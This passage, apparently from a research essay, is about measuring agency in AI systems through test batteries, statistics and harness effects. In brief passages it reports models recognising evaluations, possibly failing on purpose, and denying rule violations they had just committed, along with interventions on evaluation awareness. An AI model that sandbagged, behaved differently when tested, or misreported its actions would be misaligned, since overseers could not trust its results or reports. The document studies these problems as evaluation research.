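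### A thousand runs from one model

Two crows hatched from different eggs and learned different things. Two runs of a language model start from the same weights, and usually differ only because the software picks each token partly at random. A thousand runs might therefore count as a thousand subjects, as one subject tested a thousand times, or as something in between. They are not quite like a thousand trials with one crow either, because each new run starts with no memory of the others. (Which software around the model belongs to the subject is a separate problem.)

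Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, using two games that reward players for anticipating an opponent. They tested 251 people and 2,099 language-model agents, but the agents were all runs of four models. In one game, the player chose each turn whether to work or shirk, and the opponent chose whether to inspect. How often players switched choices varied more among people than among runs of any one model, as one would expect if runs of a model are more like repeated tests of one individual than tests of different individuals.

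The right way to count the sample depends on the claim. If the claim is that GPT-5 earns about as much as people do in the inspection game, runs of GPT-5 are the right sample. If the claim is that language models can anticipate an opponent, the sample is closer to four models, two of them made by OpenAI.

Suppose a tester gives *k* models a tool test and runs each one *m* times. The standard error of the average pass rate, as an estimate for models in general, is

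standard error = √(*B*² / *k* + *W*² / (*km*))

*B* is the standard deviation of pass rates between models, and *W* is the standard deviation between runs of the same model. More runs reduce only the part that contains *W*. Suppose that models pass half of the time on average and that *B* is 20 percentage points. Because each run either passes or fails, *W* is then about 46 points. The table shows the standard error for four ways of dividing 1,000 runs.

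| Models | Runs of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1,000 | 20.1 |
| **4** | 250 | 10.1 |
| **40** | 25 | 3.5 |
| **1,000** | 1 | 1.6 |

A tester who treated 1,000 runs of four models as 1,000 independent subjects would report the uncertainty in the bottom row, but the true uncertainty would be more than six times as large. Even with a million runs of those four models, the uncertainty would be 10 points. In practice it would probably be larger, since models share much of their training text and some are built from others.

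### Failures that mislead

Software can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to what the test measures. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to early research on whether dogs have object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did not reliably find the reward, and researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the reward. Other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

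Their example from software is the mistakes language models made when adding large numbers. A model receives digits in groups, which may not line up with the places in the number. Cut into threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Cut from the right, it becomes 1, 234 and 567, so the last group always contains the hundreds, tens and units. Forcing models to group digits from the right made them much better at arithmetic, so many of their mistakes had come from the format and not from an inability to add.

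In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for missing a side factor that keeps a competent model from performing well. They also warn against dismissing a model's method only because people do the task differently. For example, an agent that looks up its goal in a notes file before every step shouldn't fail a test of goal-directedness just because a crow has to remember its goal.

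Such side factors can enter a tool test in many places. Suppose the hotel-price agent keeps requesting Lyon prices after the cancellation. This would look like a habit even if the harness had shortened the agent's history and dropped the message about the workshop. In that case, the agent would be like a rat that had never learned that the pellets were bad.

Recognising a test can cause false failures too, as when Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse because they had the wrong idea of what an evaluation measured. A model might even fail on purpose. Neuropsychologists check patients for this with a memory test that offers two answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about 50 out of 100 right, and would score 30 or lower only about once in 25,000 attempts, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The method also works on software,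 but it won't catch a model that aims for 50.

### What copying and replaying can repair

Software also allows experiments that no animal researcher could run. A tester can start any number of identical copies of the model, or save a run at any point and continue it in different ways. With access to the weights, the tester can also examine or change what happens inside the model.

Copies of a model give the tester a fair control group. Rats in two groups always differ a little in their history, so researchers need enough rats for the differences to average out. With a model, the tester could restart the hotel-price run 200 times from just before the cancellation and, in half of those runs, change only which event is cancelled. Any consistent difference in the calls must then come from that change. Every run is also a first trial, and each animal can provide only one.

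An earlier experiment by Schulz, which Schulz and Scheuber include in their audit, used pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but the rewards depended on the actions for only one of them. In all 16 pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards later learned a new task faster. This is strong evidence that control made the difference in that model. It is much weaker evidence about language models in general, because all 32 copies came from one model, and testing more copies of it wouldn't show whether other models behave the same way.

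Replaying a run can expose many false failures. When the agent makes another call for Lyon prices, the tester can split off a copy and ask it whether the workshop is still going ahead, without affecting the original run. If the copy can't answer correctly, the test has failed to devalue anything, but if it can, the continued calls are better evidence of a habit. Replaying is less reliable for reconstructing real events. When Järviniemi and colleagues reran the hacking incident, the people under attack really were simulated, so the model's bad reasoning now led to a true conclusion.

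Examining a model's internals can help researchers deal with the problem of models recognizing tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected awareness of being tested to a specific choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of which way those choices shifted, or how far. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of tests that Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a more direct method, in which researchers dampened internal signals associated with being tested or monitored. The model then cooperated more with human misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Its awareness of tests had therefore probably been improving some results but not others, unless the dampening also changed something else.

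Testers can avoid the problem of recognition by using situations that arise in ordinary work. For example, real workshops get cancelled, and a company could check its records to see how its agents responded. It couldn't control for other differences between those cases, though it could replay some of them with the cancellation removed.

The influence of training text is the hardest of these problems to fix. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering descriptions of specific evaluations out of pretraining text, but says the case for this still rests heavily on intuition. A developer could filter out papers about trap tubes in the same way, but removing every story in which someone abandons an errand that has become pointless would also remove much of what makes the model useful. Programs that learn only by trial and error have no text to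 extrapolate from, but their results don't show what a language model would do.

A more promising approach is to change the model's internal activity while keeping its input the same, because extrapolation from the input can't explain a difference between two runs on identical text. Schulz and Scheuber take their example from research on learned helplessness, in which animals given inescapable shocks later fail to escape even when they can. For decades, psychologists thought these animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. A rival theory was that passivity is the normal response to prolonged shocks, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

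Amat and colleagues tested the theories against each other by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to stop the shocks. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the rival theory predicted.

The equivalent for the hotel-price agent would be to change its internal representation of whether the workshop is going ahead, without changing its prompt, and see whether the calls for Lyon stop. Even if they do, the representation might belong to a character the model learned from text, such as a conscientious assistant, so the tester would need a further test. This is hard to do in practice because current models rarely store such things separately, so changing what the model represents about the workshop may also change what it represents about Lyon, hotels or the user.

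## Can the tests be combined into a working threshold?

The devaluation test shows whether a system responds to the value of an outcome, and the better versions of the repair, trap-tube and chain tests show whether it responds to causes. An agent has to do both, so a threshold would need to combine several tests.

### A battery of five tests

All five tests can use the same design, with 20 trials each. In half of the trials, the tester makes a change that should alter what the system does, and in the other half a similar change that should not. A system that always reacts or never reacts gets 10 right. The devaluation test differs slightly, because the tester makes one of two outcomes worthless in every trial. In that test, a system that always favours the same outcome also gets 10 right. The pass mark for each test is 15.

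| | Measure | Control | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repair** | Whether the system changes its method after a fault | A brief outage instead of a lasting fault | Changes method only if repeating the call can't work |
| **Causal controls** | Whether it makes a slow detour to fetch something | The thing has no effect | Makes the detour only if the thing is useful |
| **Unprompted tool making** | Whether it writes a tool that nobody mentioned | A ready-made tool works | Writes one only if it has no working tool |
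| **Chain controls** | Whether it drops a chain of steps when a shortcut appears | The shortcut gives the wrong answer | Drops the chain only for a real shortcut |
| **Devaluation** | Which of two repeated actions it stops, with no feedback from either | The other outcome loses its value | Stops the action whose outcome is worthless |

The repair test needs varied faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists several that occur in real use, including timeouts, limits on how often a system may call a function, incomplete responses and changes to the data format.

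Testers should score the action log and ignore what the system says it did. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, had language models serve customers of a simulated bank. In an exploratory analysis, 26% of the models' rule violations came with a message denying the action the model had just taken. A hotel-price agent could likewise write that it has stopped checking Lyon while still calling the function.

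The tester also needs a rule for combining the results. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, score systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then average the scores. An average of 3.0 puts a system on the second-highest of five levels, and 3.6 on the highest. They call these cut-offs provisional. A system that never acts without a prompt scores 0 on volition, but with full marks on everything else it still averages 3.2, enough for the second-highest level. Similarly, a system could fail the battery's devaluation test and still average well if it scored high on the other four tests.

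A better rule would require passing the devaluation test and at least two of the repair, causal and chain tests. Tool making would count only as supporting evidence, because requiring it would exclude most four-year-old children.

Suppose agents pass each test 90% of the time, instruments pass each 10% of the time, and the results are independent. Under this rule, 87% of agents and 0.3% of instruments would pass the battery. If the rule required all five tests, only 59% of agents would pass. But the results are unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others. The share of instruments that pass could then be as high as 10%.

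### Luck and error rates

A system that guesses has a 50% chance of success on each trial, and about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 trials right and so passing a given test. It would pass at least one of the five tests about 10% of the time, so testers should report every test, not only the ones the system passed.

The pass mark can also wrongly fail a system. A system with a long-run accuracy of 90% would fail a 20-trial test about 1% of the time, but one with an accuracy of 75% would fail 38% of the time.

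Even a battery of tests that correctly classifies 90% of agents and 90% of instruments can produce misleading results if agents are rare.

| Share of tested systems that are agents | "Agent" verdicts that are wrong | "Instrument" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 92% | 0.1% |
| **10%** | 50% | 1.2% |
| **50%** | 10% | 10% |

If one system in ten is an agent, half of the "agent" verdicts are wrong. A system that also passed a second battery with different tasks would have a 90% chance of being an agent, provided that the two batteries' errors were independent. Repeating the same battery would help much less, because whatever caused a wrong verdict the first time would probably cause it again.

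Nobody knows what share of AI systems are agents, or what the battery's error rates are. Researchers could estimate the error rates for a narrower question, whether a system is sensitive to the outcomes of its actions, by building systems whose workings they know. One group could act on stored values, like the simulated crow that keeps fetching sticks after the meat has made it ill. Another could calculate the consequences of each action before choosing. The second group should pass the battery and the first should fail. The results would show how well the battery detects this sensitivity in simple programs, but its error rates for language models could be quite different.

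### Four invented systems

The table gives illustrative scores for four imaginary systems. The scripted pipeline converts invoices every night in a fixed order and emails a report. The chatbot's only tool is web search. The coding agent has a command line and starts each task with an empty history. The tool-building agent uses the same model as the coding agent, but its harness saves the scripts the agent writes and makes them available in later tasks.

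| | Scripted pipeline | Chatbot with search | Coding agent | Tool-building agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repair** | Fail | Uncertain | Pass | Pass |
| **Causal controls** | Fail | Uncertain | Pass | Uncertain |
| **Unprompted tool making** | Fail | No opportunity | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| **Chain controls** | Fail | No opportunity | Pass | Pass |
| **Devaluation** | Fail | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

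The chatbot's result on repair is uncertain because it can do little about a broken search except reword the query. Twenty successful rewordings might show flexibility or just a habit of rewording. For the causal controls, in half of the trials the tester says that the search covers nothing after 2020 and then asks about 2026. The chatbot searches anyway, but its harness may force a search before every answer. Devaluation is hard to apply because the chatbot's work ends with each answer, leaving almost no ongoing action for it to stop.

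The chatbot can't write a program or use one tool to get another, so those tests don't measure what its model can do. The same model might pass both tests if someone gave it a command line. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly argues that a person's brain does not lose its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its intended actions.

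The coding agent scored 14 out of 20 on tool making. It wrote a parser in all ten trials where it needed one, but also in six of the ten where the existing reader worked. The score is one short of the pass mark, so the tester should run more trials before drawing a conclusion. On devaluation the agent scored 18, but other language models that read the same messages predicted its behaviour, so extrapolation could still explain the result. This matters less for the repair and causal tests, which are meant to show only what the system responds to.

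The tool-building agent's results are uncertain mainly because of its library. In the causal test, the agent makes useless backups, but a script saved from an earlier task makes them automatically, so the tester should repeat the test with an empty library. In the tool-making test, a rule in the harness may have started the tool-building. In the devaluation test, the model stops requesting Lyon prices, but a script it scheduled earlier keeps fetching them. The model passes but the whole system fails, so the verdict depends on which of them the tester set out to assess.

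### The case for a single cut-off

People treat agents differently from other things. For example, someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables learns not to leave mugs there. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) take this difference as a reason to keep a single cut-off. They argue that people rely on machines without trusting them, so a system with only some of the qualities of an agent still needs fail-safes.

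Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil define an agent as something whose actions and goals always depend on its own accessible history, the range of things it can do, and its environment, and whose actions change all three. Under this definition, an agent also forms new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack other objects. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not agents, partly because people still prescribed what the models should learn. They thought one could argue that the characters in Smallville, a simulated town where each character's memories shaped its later plans, were agents, but only within the simulation. Their conclusion about language models may no longer apply to systems that keep notes and tools between tasks.

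This cut-off and the battery can give different results. The coding agent could pass the battery with almost no history of its own, while a Smallville character can meet the definition without being tested on whether it abandons pointless plans. The argument about trust is also weaker than it looks, because trust can vary by degree even if agency doesn't. Banks, for example, require a second signature on large payments even though their employees are undoubtedly agents.

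A cut-off is at least practical, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used one to choose 30 products to document. A product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, have write access to a computer, do most tasks independently and cope with vague instructions. It also had to meet criteria for impact and availability. These conditions are fairly easy to check because they concern abilities and access. But a system that made its three calls by rote could meet them, and the Index explicitly does not attribute humanlike agency to the products.

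### Degrees and profiles

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, by Brinnae Bent, sets a minimum for counting as an agent and grades the systems that meet it. A system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Bent then rates each qualifying system as threshold, intermediate or advanced on the five dimensions that Lassiter and Bent later used to organise their metrics. Bent calls the overall degree "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

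An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner gets an intermediate rating for autonomy and coherence over time, a threshold rating for its goals and its interaction with the environment, and its lowest rating for learning. These ratings describe the robot better than "agent" or "not an agent" would. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case, because two systems with similar designs can differ in whether they meet the minimum, depending on how developers implemented them.

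The profile's usefulness depends on what it measures. The robot gets part of its autonomy rating for returning to the charging station when its power is low, but this doesn't show whether it returns in order to charge. Some of the metrics that Lassiter and Bent collected resemble parts of the test battery. One is the share of multi-step tasks in which a system recovers from its own early errors. Another, the "chain robustness score", is the share of chains of three or more steps that it completes. But a reliable script of 200 commands would have a chain robustness score of 100%, and none of the metrics tests whether a system stops when its goal loses its value.

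Profiles also make it hard to say which of two systems is more of an agent. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use eight dimensions instead of five, so a total score could depend on which list the tester used. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that no single scale will work, because the conditions for agency can occur separately. It proposes a partial order, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. If one system repairs faults better and another responds better to devaluation, neither has to count as more of an agent.

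A minimum can coexist with such a profile. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements, including a standing intent and feedback that leads to revision, and treats everything above that as a matter of degree. The rule for the battery similarly gives a verdict, but the tester can still publish all five scores.

### Agency as something people ascribe

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject both cut-offs and degrees. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, when deciding who is accountable, rather than a property inside an individual. Grammar can give clues to these attributions in languages such as Samoan, which mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell". Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people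 treated a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

They warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame for harm from the developer to an opaque neural network. A battery of tests could make this easier, because a company could cite its model's passing results as evidence of agency.

Abel and colleagues give a more formal reason to think that agency depends on the observer. Behaviour alone can never establish what a system values, because any behaviour is consistent with a system that has no preferences, for which all actions are equally good. But they also cite work suggesting that interventions can narrow the possibilities. A system without preferences has no reason to stop checking Lyon when someone cancels the workshop there, or to stop checking Oslo when someone cancels the conference instead. If a system consistently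 does both, it becomes much less plausible that it has no preferences.

Timaite and Castelle are right that no test result can determine who should answer for an action. But they also say it is nonsensical to claim that AI systems are becoming more agentic. That goes too far if "agentic" refers to specified behaviour, because the label we give the system doesn't affect whether the calls for Lyon stop.

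### Why the cut-off depends on its use

Suppose that a system has a probability *p* of being an agent. Treating an instrument as an agent costs *F*, and treating an agent as an instrument costs *M*. The expected cost of treating the system as an agent is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of treating it as an instrument is *pM*. It is therefore better to treat it as an agent when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

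In research, a false claim that a system is an agent can mislead later studies, while a missed agent can be retested by other researchers. If a false claim does four times as much harm as a missed agent, the cut-off is an 80% probability that the system is an agent. With the error rates above and one agent in ten systems, a system that passes the battery has a 50% chance of being an agent, so researchers shouldn't yet call it one. If it also passed an independent battery, the probability would rise to 90%, which is above the cut-off.

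In oversight, missing an agent is probably worse than taking unnecessary precautions. If it is 19 times as bad, overseers should take precautions whenever the probability of agency is above 5%. An untested system already has a 10% chance of being an agent, so precautions should be the default. Overseers could drop them if the system failed the battery, which would reduce the probability to about 1%. They therefore need the battery to rule out agency, rather than to prove it as researchers do.

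Some precautions should stay in place whatever the test results, because a scripted pipeline with permission to delete files can do a lot of damage without being an agent. Chiappetta and Mahari describe a contract-drafting system that might insert harmful clauses without anyone noticing. They suggest requiring a lawyer to approve the key clauses and limiting the changes the system can make on its own. Those measures would be sensible even if the system were an instrument rather than an agent.

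Liability is harder to fit into the formula. Chiappetta and Mahari explain that the law does not generally recognise AI systems as persons, so liability has to fall on people or companies. A verdict of "agent" can't make the system liable, but a developer might use it to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A verdict of "instrument" might result in too much blame for a user who made a reasonable request. The separate test results may be more useful to a court than the combined verdict. If a company knew that its booking agent had failed the devaluation test, it could hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen the agent continuing to book rooms for a cancelled event.

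### When to test again

If a tester assesses a model and its harness as a pair, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does on medical tasks, changing either part produces an untested system. Most of the evidence on how much this matters in practice concerns performance rather than agency.

Some differences between harnesses are large. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's pass rate varied by less than one percentage point across harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Huyut found that one model followed the bank's rules in 93.6% of cases when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, but in 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. That model ranked first of four in the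 first harness and last in the second, while another showed no detectable difference between harnesses.

Performance can also vary between identical runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between getting the same result each time and taking similar steps to reach it. Both matter to the battery, which scores the steps as well as the result. Because results can vary between runs, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared switching harnesses with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in three harnesses on 45 hard programming tasks. No harness was consistently best, and switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same one.

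A few combinations of harness and model still stood out. The harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one model, but 14 points higher than one of them with another model. The lower scores coincided with responses that hit a length limit, which OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. In the battery, testers could mistake such a response for a failure to repair a fault. Many changes of harness may therefore make no difference, but testers can't tell which ones from another model's results.

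A new model version needs to be retested even if the harness stays the same. The sentence about a benchmark, for instance, substantially changed Claude Fable 5.2's behaviour but had hardly affected Fable 5.1.

The simplest retest is to run the old system twice and the new one once. The difference between the two old runs shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. Twenty trials per test are too few, because a system whose long-run success rate had fallen from 90% to 75% would still pass 62% of the time. Liu and Han estimate that 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

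The tool-building agent needs retesting even if its developer changes nothing, because every script it saves changes what it can do in the next task. The tester could record the contents of the script library with the result and repeat the battery after, say, every 50 new scripts.
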